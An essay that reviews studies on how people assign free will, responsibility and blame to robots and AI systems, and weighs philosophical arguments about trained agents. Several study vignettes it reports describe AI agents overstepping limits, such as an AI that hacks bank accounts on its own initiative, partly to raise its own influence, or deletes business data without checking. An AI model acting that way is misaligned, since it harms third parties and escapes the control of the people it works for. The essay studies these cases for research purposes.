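People might say that a robot knows something and still deny that it feels anything. Findings so far conflict on whether people think feeling matters for freedom. In a 2015 experiment by Joshua Shepherd, a humanoid robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that such robots really feel pain, have emotions and deliberate consciously tended to call Sal free and responsible, while those who read that the robots have no conscious experience tended not to.

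In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Nahmias, Allen and Loveall investigated why consciousness might be important for free will. They suspected that an agent is free only if things matter to it, and that nothing can matter to an agent that feels no satisfaction or disappointment. Freedom would then require phenomenal consciousness, the capacity for felt experience. The idea draws on Strawson's account of responsibility and Frankfurt's later work on caring.

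In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or robots that look, talk and act exactly like humans. One of them yells and guards its hand after a car door slams on it, and another apologises for spilling water on someone. Participants ascribed less free will, responsibility and feeling to the robots, even though the behaviour was identical. The robots' averages were close to the midpoint, which Nahmias and his co-authors take as a sign that people were unsure. Participants who believed that the robots were conscious gave them higher ratings for everything, but the researchers did not experimentally vary this belief, so the correlation doesn't show that it caused the higher ratings.

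The second study assigned half of its 278 students to read that the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions", and the other half to read that the robots only appear to. The robots described as conscious were rated about 0.31 points higher for free will on a seven-point scale, which is just at the threshold of significance, but not significantly higher for moral responsibility. In a mediation analysis, ratings of emotion, including simple feelings such as fear and social ones such as guilt and pride, accounted for almost all of the rise in free will. Ratings of sensation, such as really hearing music, had no significant mediating effect.

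This fits the idea that caring is what counts, but the support is fragile. There was hardly any effect to divide up. Participants also read in the story that the conscious robots have emotions, so their emotion ratings partly reflect which story they read. Björnsson made the same objection to Sripada's questions about Dr. Z. The order of the two judgments is again uncertain. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) found that changing whether an agent's behaviour is deterministically caused can change how much consciousness people ascribe to the agent. Judgments about agency may therefore shape judgments about consciousness, as well as the other way round.

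Another objection comes from Sytsma and Snater (2021), who argue in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* that non-philosophers mostly don't have the idea of phenomenal consciousness. In ordinary use, a conscious person is awake, aware of what is going on and in control. If participants understood "conscious" this way, they would naturally connect it with free will, and the connection would not be evidence about felt experience. This is a strong objection to the correlation in the first study, where participants had to interpret "conscious experiences" for themselves, but it has less force against the second, which spelled out what the robots feel and found no significant change in ratings of their ability to reason.

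Nahmias and his co-authors also varied where the robots' abilities came from, which matters more for AI systems that acquire their dispositions by training. In one version, the robots learn from their interactions and change over time. In the other, programmers have put in everything the robots need in advance. This made no discernible difference to any rating in either study, whereas in the human cases the origin of a man's desires can change his ratings by two points. The researchers suspect that people think of robots as programmed regardless of what they read in a few sentences. It may also matter that participants judged these robots in general and not for a particular wrong. Comparing a robot that had learned to steal from its owner with one that a programmer had built to steal would match the stories about Plum and Bill more closely.

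The finding that consciousness did not raise responsibility agrees with a broader review. Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, combined psychological experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that ordinary people regard some existing AI systems as moral agents without believing that these systems are conscious or have free will. People also hold the users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. Noh connects this with a functionalist view on which we should count some AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people the systems affect. In Dawtry and Callan's second experiment, for example, participants gave both robots and machines close to the lowest possible rating for feeling, but still blamed the robots more than the machines.

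Shepherd's participants, by contrast, mostly declined to hold an unconscious robot responsible. The results may differ because Shepherd told people explicitly that the robot feels nothing, whereas a typical story about a biased algorithm or a car crash doesn't mention consciousness. People who don't ascribe consciousness to a system may never have considered whether it is conscious. Even if they have, Noh's conclusion could mean either that ordinary people think something can be responsible without being free or conscious, or that they mean something different by "responsible" when they talk about a machine.

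### What a blame rating for a machine means

A blame rating for a robot is close to a judgment of basic desert only if the participant thinks the robot deserves to suffer. Someone who gives a robot 5 out of 7 for blame may instead think that its behaviour caused the harm or that somebody ought to fix it, or may be speaking loosely, like a driver who blames the satnav.

Studies appear to disagree about whether people blame robots partly because the midpoints of their scales mean different things. Stuart and Kneer's scale ran from "no blame at all" to "a lot of blame", so even a 2 counts as some blame and a 4 as a fair amount. Dawtry and Callan asked how far people agreed that the robot was morally responsible and blameworthy, so a 4 was neutral. Their participants blamed the advanced military robot more than the basic one, but its average rating was 3.53, so on balance they denied that it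 was to blame.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are speaking only figuratively when they say that a machine knows something. In an earlier draft, they had predicted that people would back down when pressed and say that the AI didn't "really" know. After the main questions, participants therefore saw four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the cautious wordings for the robot but not for the human. The pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the robot and the human (p = .390), and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say the robot knows.

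The test is a good idea, but it was too easy to pass. Participants rated each statement separately and did not have to choose between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could consistently agree with all the statements. Quotation marks around "knew" would normally suggest that the human didn't know, yet participants rated the phrase much the same for him as for the robot, so many of them probably ignored the marks. The alternatives also concerned only knowledge, so participants could not say that the robot was "to blame" in quotation marks.

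When people blame a machine, they might mean only that it caused the harm. Dawtry and Callan's first two experiments can't rule this out, because their blame score includes agreement that the machine "caused this accident to happen". Other results are evidence against this. The robot on the farm causes the same pollution whether or not it knows about it, and people blamed it far more when it knew. Kneer and Stuart's three robots all used the same fertiliser, and participants thought that all three had acted about equally wrongly, but they blamed the simplest one less. So blame for a machine depends partly on what the machine knows, much as blame for a person does.

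People may, however, distinguish between moral responsibility and blameworthiness more for machines than for humans. In their third experiment, Dawtry and Callan asked separately whether the robot, the commanding officer and the operator were "morally responsible" and "blameworthy". The two answers correlated at 0.79 for the officer and 0.80 for the operator, so participants treated the phrases as nearly interchangeable for the humans. For the robot, the correlation was only 0.44. Uniformly low scores don't explain this, since the robot's ratings varied at least as much as those of the humans. Many participants must have accepted one phrase for the robot while rejecting the other. Dawtry and Callan averaged the two answers and did not ask which phrase people preferred, or why.

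Questions about punishment come closer to measuring desert. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research on whether people want to punish AI and found very little research. One widely cited study of self-driving cars, by Adam Waytz and colleagues, measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed". This treats destruction as the machine's equivalent of punishment, but people also destroy faulty brakes without meaning to punish them.

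The most informative experiments in the review are by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, who described harm by AI systems in medicine and war. Participants held the AI moderately responsible and wanted to punish it. They were largely unwilling to grant it independence or property of its own, which the researchers think it would need in order to be punished. They thought punishment could only reform the system, not serve as retribution or a deterrent. On this evidence, punishing an AI is close to correcting it, and blaming it is close to saying that it needs correction. That reading also explains why knowledge matters. If a robot had the relevant information and poisoned the water anyway, its decision-making needs repair, while a robot that lacked the information just needs better data.

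People do not always behave as they say, though. Ungless and colleagues compare Lima's results with an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. This looks like retaliation that they could not justify on reflection, and it is hard to see it as repair. If some blame ratings express the same impulse, they are evidence of people's anger more than of their considered views about what machines deserve.

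*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also found a mismatch between ratings and behaviour. Participants judged people who had received advice from a human or an AI, and could actually punish them. They rated a person as less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but the punishments did not show the same pattern. Because the targets were human, the experiment doesn't show how anyone would treat a machine. It does show that a responsibility rating is an uncertain guide to what people will do, even when everyone agrees that the target can be punished.

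### Language models and AI agents

By 2026, experimenters could ask about AI systems that participants had used themselves. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first learned three tests for legal fault: whether a party took too little care, whether the harm would have happened without its conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then said whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself were at fault, and assigned each a percentage of the fault. The researchers explained only afterwards that the law does not allow an AI system to bear any fault.

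Nguyen and colleagues report that 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. They present this as a large number, and it is large for a court, which has to reassign that fault to somebody else. But nearly two thirds assigned the AI no fault, although nobody had told them at that point that they couldn't. Stuart and Kneer report that in Malle's experiments of the 2010s, some 60% to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent. Malle's participants judged a machine that had faced a moral dilemma, while the jurors had three other parties to choose from and had just learned a legal definition of fault, so the difference does not show that people have become more lenient. The comparison does suggest that readiness to blame a machine depends heavily on whether people are able to blame anyone else.

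The legal definition is useful because it specifies what participants were supposed to mean. It also moves the question away from desert, since a juror can find that a system failed all three tests without thinking that it deserves anything.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are more like the autonomous robots in the older stories than chatbots are. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) begins with a story in which an ordinary user tells an AI system to generate money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. The 50 participants rated how likely the outcome would have been without the AI and without the user. The average ratings were 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without the user, so they thought the outcome depended more on the AI. When they explained their judgments, 20% mentioned the system's autonomy and 6% its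 capability.

The researchers offer three explanations: the AI acted closer in time to the theft, it broke a moral rule while the user had made an innocent request, or participants made assumptions about what the AI and the user each intended and foresaw. All three would apply equally to a human assistant who robbed a bank after being told to raise some money. Since all participants read the same story, the experiment can't show that people judge an AI agent differently from such an assistant. The question about likelihood is also a poor guide to blame, because people don't blame a crowbar even if the burglary would have been very unlikely without it.

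## How people divide blame among machine, user and developer

When an AI system hacks a bank, people can blame the system, the user who gave it a task, or the company that built it. Readers of Plum's story have a similar choice between Plum and the neuroscientists. In the human experiments, people blamed a wrongdoer somewhat less when someone else had intended his crime, and much less when that person had also changed what he wanted. If people judge machines in the same way, we should expect them to blame a machine less when a user ordered the crime or a developer built the system to commit it.

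The story about the AI that steals money for its user comes from the first of five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45.0. The other four studies varied who chose the crime, who carried it out and who else was involved.

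### Who chose the crime

In the second study, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions. In the first, a user called Henry Brown tells the AI to get money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank. In the second, he asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he says only that he has political ambitions and wants campaign funds. The AI works out that money would increase its own influence in society and hacks the bank for that reason.

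| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The AI, to get money for the user | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI, for its own purposes | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI breaks into the same accounts in every version, but participants blamed it 26 points less when Henry had ordered the break-in. They also saw Henry as the greater cause in that version, although the AI acted last. In earlier research on one human carrying out another's instructions, people had usually seen the one who carried them out as the greater cause.

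When the AI chose the crime, the study detected no difference in how much readers blamed it, whether it was serving Henry's goal or its own. People who care about the ultimate source of an action might have blamed the AI more when the goal was also its own. But with just over 50 readers per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

Oddly, people blamed the user, Henry, as much in the last version, where he only talked about his plans, as in the version where he asked for quick money. Individual ratings varied widely, so the average of 49 probably combines people who hardly blamed him with people who blamed him a great deal.

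The wording may have enlarged the main effect. In the first version Henry is "malicious", while in the second the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Readers learn from these phrases whose decision it was, much as they learned from the farm story what Jarvis knew.

### Swapping the human and the AI

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of human and AI. Another 160 people read either that an AI tells Henry to hack the bank, or that it tells him only to generate money and he himself decides to hack the bank. Combined with the second study, this let them compare how much people blame a human and an AI in each role.

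| Role | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 93.9 | 73.7 |

Participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI in every role. The AI's actions therefore explain why it got more blame than the user in the original story, and participants would have blamed a human who did the same even more.

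An order also lowered blame for the human, Henry, by only 7 points, compared with 26 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to depart from its instructions, whereas a human who goes along with a criminal order seems to share the intention behind it. If so, an order to a machine has some of the same effect as the drug in Murray and Lombrozo's story, because it determines what the agent will do. This remains a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the AI could have refused.

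The contrast is less certain for two reasons. Henry's 93.9 is close to the top of the scale, which may have reduced the difference between the two ratings of him. He also has no particular reason to obey a chatbot, so its instructions are a poor excuse for robbing a bank. A human employee following a manager's orders would be a better match for an AI following a user's.

Even the obedient AI received almost half of the available blame, so at least some participants did not see it as a mere tool.

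### Adding a developer, and dividing the machine

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Henry orders the hacking. The developer had found in safety tests that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the AI chooses the hacking. The developer had failed to test it adequately, and Henry leaves it unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping.

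The fifth study again left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which interprets Henry's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. Each of these studies recruited 160 people.

| Who chose the hacking | Parties in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | AI and user | 47.4 | 86.7 | – |
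| The user | AI, user and developer | 49.2 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| The user | Model, tool and user | Model 48.1, tool 49.7 | 92.9 | – |
| The AI | AI and user | 73.7 | 49.7 | – |
| The AI | AI, user and developer | 68.5 | 36.4 | 82.2 |
| The AI | Model, tool and user | Model 69.9, tool 79.3 | 28.2 | – |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. When the AI chose the crime, they blamed the developer more than they blamed the AI. In that version, they blamed the user, Henry, 13 points less than in the story without a developer, and his causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's ratings did not fall significantly. When Henry had ordered the crime himself, adding a developer did not significantly change how much participants blamed him.

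Carro and Lagnado's data do not establish their conclusion that a new human actor in the chain changes only how people judge the other humans. Blame for the user fell, but the drop was barely significant (p = .044). Blame for the AI also fell, by 5 points, and the two drops did not differ significantly.

The fifth study is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Dividing the AI added no human, yet blame for the user dropped by 21 points when the AI had chosen the crime. This time the user's rating changed significantly more than the AI's. People may spread responsibility over however many parties a story describes, or a detailed account of the machinery may make the user's vague request seem less important.

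The samples may also have differed. Participants in the second study averaged 38 years old, and those in the fourth and fifth averaged about 45 or 46. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to the studies, some of these gaps may reflect who took part. They could remove this doubt by running all the versions in a single experiment.

According to the paper, dividing the AI into two components lowered its average causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The correct figure is 73.5, the average of the two components.

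People blamed the tool slightly more than the other component, the model (p = .039), although the model had turned a request for money into instructions to hack a bank. Carro and Lagnado connect this with the human studies in which people blamed the one closest to the harm. When people judged Henry and the AI, however, they put more blame on the one who chose the crime.

### Developers who did not want the crime

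The developer in these stories never wants the bank hacked, so the developer's small effect on blame for the AI doesn't establish whether people excuse a machine because of its maker. In Phillips and Shaw's experiments, a government that caused a famine by mistake reduced the workers' blame less than one that had planned their raid. A careless developer resembles the government that made the mistake. To test whether people blame a machine less when its maker intended the crime, as they do with a manipulated human, researchers would need a story in which the developer builds the AI to rob the bank.

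Participants blamed the developer about as much when it knew of the danger (77.8) as when it had failed to look for it (82.2). This is surprising, because knowledge made a large difference to blame for the farm robot, and participants thought the hacking was more foreseeable to the developer that knew. But the version with the knowing developer also included a malicious user, who may have drawn some blame away from the developer.

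Carro and Lagnado also believe their results count against a "responsibility gap", the idea that when an autonomous system does harm, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. Participants did blame someone, but they had read that the developer's tests fell short of technical standards. People who worry about a gap have in mind cases where everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something nobody could have predicted. To test for such a gap, a study would need a story with a careful developer.

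Another result bears on Murray and Lombrozo's counterfactual account, which ties responsibility to how firmly an outcome depends on the agent. Participants rated how likely the theft would have been without Henry. When he had ordered it, the average rose from 24 in the story without a developer to 59 in the story with one, perhaps because people thought such a dangerous system would eventually have robbed a bank for someone else. But his blame stayed at 87. His wish to rob the bank seems to have been enough for people to blame him that much, even when the theft depended less on him.

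### A chatbot therapist and its designer

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) uses stories in which a clinician, Carol, refers a patient to a mental health service, and the patient harms herself a few hours after using it. In half of the stories, the service is BeBetter, a virtual assistant that Alex's company developed. In the other half, it is a helpline where Ben answers calls and Alex is the lead trainer. Depending on the story, BeBetter or Ben calms the patient and guides her through breathing exercises, follows a script without responding to what she says, or is uncaring.

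The 298 participants blamed BeBetter and Ben about equally at each level of empathy, but they judged Alex and Carol, the people behind them, differently. When Ben was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than they blamed Alex or Carol, but they did not blame an uncaring BeBetter significantly more than either. Participants also assigned more blame overall to the three parties in the stories about the AI.

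Qiao and colleagues suggest that people see a closer connection between a developer and an AI than between a trainer and a human therapist. Participants also thought that Alex, the developer, could foresee the harm better than BeBetter, the AI, when BeBetter followed a script or was uncaring. When the therapist was an uncaring human, Ben, they thought he could foresee the harm better than Alex, his trainer.

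This is roughly what one would expect if people trace a machine's faults to its maker. But doing so did not excuse the machine, at least compared with Ben, whom nobody had designed. Only about 50 people read each version, so the study may have missed a difference between BeBetter and Ben. Participants' written explanations also show sharp disagreement that the averages conceal. One wrote that BeBetter should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language. Another insisted that a computer program "cannot carry ANY culpability".

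The equal blame for BeBetter and Ben conflicts with the results of the role swap, in which humans received far more blame than AI systems. The difference may be due to the kind of wrong involved. A human who robs a bank shows contempt for other people's property, and participants may hesitate to attribute such contempt to a machine. An uncaring therapist fails at a task, and people may hold a machine to the same standard of performance as a human without thinking about its motives.

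### Whether one party's blame reduces another's

In the bank stories, people did not divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties. When the AI chose the crime, the AI and the user together received 123 points, and the total rose to 187 when the developer was included. Most of the developer's blame was therefore added to the total rather than taken from the AI or the user.

A weaker kind of compensation is still possible. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, about harm to which a human and a machine had each contributed independently, on the road, in hospitals and in war. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a rule, and this effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, blame for one agent also fell as blame for the other rose, whichever was the machine.

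Neither agent in these stories controls the other, so the fall cannot be due to manipulation or orders. Murray and Lombrozo found a similar effect among humans. People judged the tourist less responsible because the businessman, who acted after him, had intended the death. This suggests another explanation for the 26-point drop in the AI's blame when Henry gave the order. Participants may have excused the AI because it was following an order, or they may have blamed it less simply because the story contained a worse culprit.

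A new version of the story could separate these explanations. Henry could ask only for money, as before, while secretly hoping that the AI will rob the bank. If people blame the AI less when Henry has this hope, the reason cannot be that the AI was following orders.

Meier and colleagues found that people apply the same standard to humans and machines, but some studies of driving have found otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues describe two of these studies. In an experiment by Edmond Awad and others, people blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both had made a mistake. In one by Matija Franklin and others, people blamed automated drivers more than humans in every situation tested.

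In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found the same pattern whether people rated each party separately or divided a total amount of blame among them. People blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of a self-driving one, and a soldier who caused harm himself more than one who had handed his duties to a robot. They blamed the manufacturer and its executives more when the human was less involved, and also when the human did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

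### Where the machine's share goes

If people who blame a machine are really blaming the company behind it, they should shift the machine's share of the blame to the company once they can no longer blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this. After their mock jurors learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, they had to divide the fault again among the victim, the company that deployed the AI and the user.

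Three jurors who judged the leaked manuscript case first divided the blame in the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they then responded differently.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | All three shared it in proportion to their earlier fault |
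| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took it, along with some of the company's share |

Jurors had assigned the AI some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. By a stricter standard, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) gave the victim or the user noticeably more than a proportional split would.

Most people who faulted the machine therefore didn't just mean the company. The law often holds an employer responsible for an employee's entire share of the fault, and few jurors treated the company this way. But the form required the percentages to add up to 100, and some jurors may have scaled up their earlier numbers without considering who was at fault for the AI's conduct. The third juror's answers are harder to explain this way, because that juror assigned the company less fault than before.

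People were also no less likely to fault the AI when the company had helped to cause the harm. They assigned the AI some fault in 37% and 40% of judgments in the two stories where the company had contributed, compared with 10% and 16% in the two where it had not. But the stories differed in many other ways, including what the AI did.

In their comments, some jurors treated the AI as independent of the company, and others treated it as the company's product. One gave 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data without checking with anyone, and did not separately blame the company. Another gave the same AI 35%, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Attributing a mind to AI explained little of this variation. Jurors who attributed more planning, or more capacity for pain and pleasure, to the AI systems they used in daily life assigned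 only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories. The correlations (0.12 and 0.11) could be due to chance.

### How the machine came to act as it does

Plum's story depends on where his egoism came from. Studies of shared blame for machines usually include little about the origin of a system's behaviour, but *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, varied how well people had designed the system. In its scenario, an AI system called Astra wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

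The first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 260 participants, varied how much control the nurse had. The nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The level of control strongly affected how responsible participants held the nurse, and it also affected their ratings of the designers and the board, but their ratings of Astra hardly changed.

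The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether Astra met two requirements that philosophers have proposed for meaningful human control. A system should respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its actions should be traceable to someone who understands it. Meeting these requirements affected responsibility ratings for the designers and the board, but not for Astra or the nurse. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the designers and 3% for the board.

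So people seem to treat bad design as the designers' fault, not as an excuse for the machine. In the human cases, a badly formed character can be the fault of whoever formed it and also excuse the person who has it. Sripada's participants partly excused Bill because Dr. Z had raised him on false information. But nobody designed Astra to let a patient die, so this experiment, like the one with the careless developer, has no counterpart to Dr. Z.

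Some people reason about machines as Pereboom hopes readers will reason about Plum. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants traced whatever an AI did to its programmer or developer. When an AI looked after its own interests, one participant said "it's a problem with the programmer". Others blamed the human in the story for continuing to argue with the AI or not switching to another.

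None of these studies makes the most direct comparisons, which are between a system whose developer secretly trained it to steal and either one that learned to steal by accident or one that an outsider altered after it had gone years without stealing. Nahmias and his co-authors came closer when they compared robots that learn with pre-programmed ones, but they did not ask about a particular wrong act.

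Of the missing versions, the system that a developer built from scratch to steal resembles the human case of Ernie, and the one that an outsider altered resembles that of Sally. If people excuse manipulated agents because someone has overwritten their earlier values, the altered system should receive less blame than the one built to steal. If another agent's intention is enough to excuse them, both systems should receive less blame than the one that learned to steal by accident. Researchers could use the bank story for all three systems and ask participants whether the AI's behaviour was out of character.

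People may also blame a developer for reasons unrelated to how it shaped the machine. *Children Hold Owners Responsible When Property Causes Harm* reports that even children hold owners responsible for damage their property does, and argues that an owner need not have caused or allowed the harm. It suggests that this is because people see property as an extension of its owner. If adults see AI systems this way, some of the developer's blame in the bank stories may come from ownership. A story in which the developer sells the system to another company before the theft would show how much blame passes from the maker to the new owner.

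### Calling an agent "rogue"

How people describe a system's independence became a practical issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to companies describing the agents as "rogue" or "autonomous". (This is Stephanie Nguyen, not the Tin Trung Nguyen who led the study of jurors.) They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, rather than the company's design and management decisions, risk building the company's defence for it.

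The bank stories only partly support this worry. Blame for the user fell sharply when the AI had acted on its own initiative, but blame for the developer did not. However, readers of both versions were told that the developer had released a system it knew to be dangerous or had neglected its tests. The word "rogue" may have more influence at the start of a real investigation, when nobody has yet established what the company did wrong. A survey about the Hugging Face break-in could test this by randomly assigning people to read about "rogue" agents or "OpenAI's" agents, then asking whom they blame.

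## What intuitions about trained AI are worth as evidence

A company that calls its AI agent "rogue" draws attention away from the fact that it trained the agent. Someone who keeps the training in mind may excuse the system instead, on the grounds that other people made it what it is. Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. A trained AI system that does harm seems not to be responsible for it.
2. It seems so because other people made the system as it is.
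3. When an agent seems to lack responsibility for some reason, that is evidence that the agent does lack it, and for that reason.
4. Therefore a trained AI system is probably not responsible for the harm it does, because other people made it as it is.

The evidence on step 1 is mixed. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a farm robot that knew about the pollution it caused, but nearly two thirds of the mock jurors assigned an AI system no fault. Step 2 is a claim about what causes the impression, and nobody has tested it with a story in which a trained system commits a particular wrong. Step 3 is a general claim about method, which some experimental philosophers reject.

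### Robots with engineered histories

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä defend the conclusion without relying on step 1. They say the intuition that robots are not moral agents is common and firm, but they think intuitions are weak evidence, so they look for an argument to justify this one.

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as feelings or the ability to reflect on their own desires. Roboticists then reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming a robot that has consciousness, emotions, desires about its own desires, and the ability to examine its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported. They argue that the robot may still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these features.

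They rely on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but years of careful thought have led her to value many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase her competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant respect, he concludes that the difference lies in their histories.

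On Mele's theory, a value is not authentically an agent's own if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. She is compelled only if she cannot voluntarily do anything that would enable her to get rid of the value. Hakli and Mäkelä think this describes robots, including robots that learn. A robot needs a goal before it can learn anything, such as maximising the score that a reward function gives its behaviour. They treat the reward function as a desire that programmers gave the robot and that it cannot give up, and they trace whatever the robot learns later to that desire. They restate the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which also considers whether humans and robots could together form a responsible group.

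Courtenage (2024), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, likewise compares a machine's design to covert manipulation, because designers fix the beliefs and desires that the machine will choose from. People design companies for a purpose too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because their decisions depend on human members, whose wills the founders did not design. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently abstract design might also leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but leaves open how abstract it would have to be. This exception could be large, because a company that trains a general-purpose assistant doesn't specify most of what the assistant will do.

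Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, rethinks his life and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do this. But the son gave up his father's values because killing had begun to trouble him, and he never chose to be someone whom killing troubles. Humans also have desires they didn't choose and can't shed, so if such desires make an agent unfree, humans are unfree too. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that nobody programmed human desires, because they say that on Mele's theory compulsion need not come from an agent.

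### The reply that humans are no different

*Artificial Moral Agency*, Seyed Zacharus Gudmunsen's thesis, describes a standard objection in machine ethics that any condition for responsibility that excludes machines because people designed them will also exclude ordinary adults. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to certain kinds of determination, not to determination as such. Gudmunsen thinks this misses the point, because Frankfurt and Fischer are also compatibilists and they regard some designed people as responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to name a feature of engineering that growing up lacks.

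The thesis proposes a test for responsibility, adapted from Deery and Nahmias's account of the event on which an action depends most firmly. If that event is another agent's action, the person is not responsible, whether or not the other agent intended the result. Evolution and chance are not agents, so ordinary humans remain responsible for most of what they do. On this view, existing AI systems are not responsible for their actions, though a system that evolved with little guidance from its designers might be. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues more broadly that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories, although some theories make such agents much harder to build than others.

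The thesis's rule poorly describes how people judged in the experiments. In Murray and Lombrozo's stories, whether a human or a pigeon started the chain of causes mattered only if the human also intended something. The rule also implies that Beth would be responsible if a natural electrical field had changed her in the same way. Gudmunsen accepts this, but Björnsson's participants excused a man changed by an infection as readily as one whom somebody had indoctrinated.

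It is also unclear whether the rule covers most trained systems. Gudmunsen reasons that if circumstances had been different, the designers would have adjusted the design to achieve the same purpose, so the system's behaviour depends firmly on the designers. That is true of behaviour they wanted. But if a company wanted an honest bookkeeping system and got one that commits fraud, nobody would have adjusted the design to preserve the fraud, and slightly different training data might have prevented it.

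### Whether to rely on cases at all

Hakli and Mäkelä discount the intuition about robots, yet their argument depends on the intuition that Beth has lost her autonomy. Some experimental philosophers make a general argument against relying on either kind of intuition. A judgment about a case is good evidence only if it depends on what matters for the question. But verdicts about responsibility shift with the reader's extraversion and the wording of the story, neither of which affects whether the person in the story is responsible. Edouard Machery, one of the researchers behind the survey of 20 countries, has argued on similar grounds that philosophers should suspend judgment about most of the cases they discuss.

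Joshua Knobe has argued that most of the intuitions philosophers study are stable across groups of people and situations. The research on free will partly supports him, since a weak influence such as extraversion can shift the average rating slightly but will seldom reverse a clear verdict. This is less reassuring about machines, because ratings for robots often lie close to the midpoint, where a small shift does change the verdict. In the seven experiments on descriptions of robots' actions, new wording was enough to reverse the pattern of praise and blame.

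An intuition's value as evidence also depends on what people are responding to, so explaining an intuition can either support or undermine it. If a woman thinks a kettle is hot because she can see steam, the explanation supports her belief, but it wouldn't if she thought so because the kettle is red. Likewise, readers who excuse Bill because Dr. Z lied to him have a good basis for their verdict, as almost everyone agrees that ignorance can excuse. That is mostly not true of readers who blame a machine more only because the story calls it an "autonomous robot".

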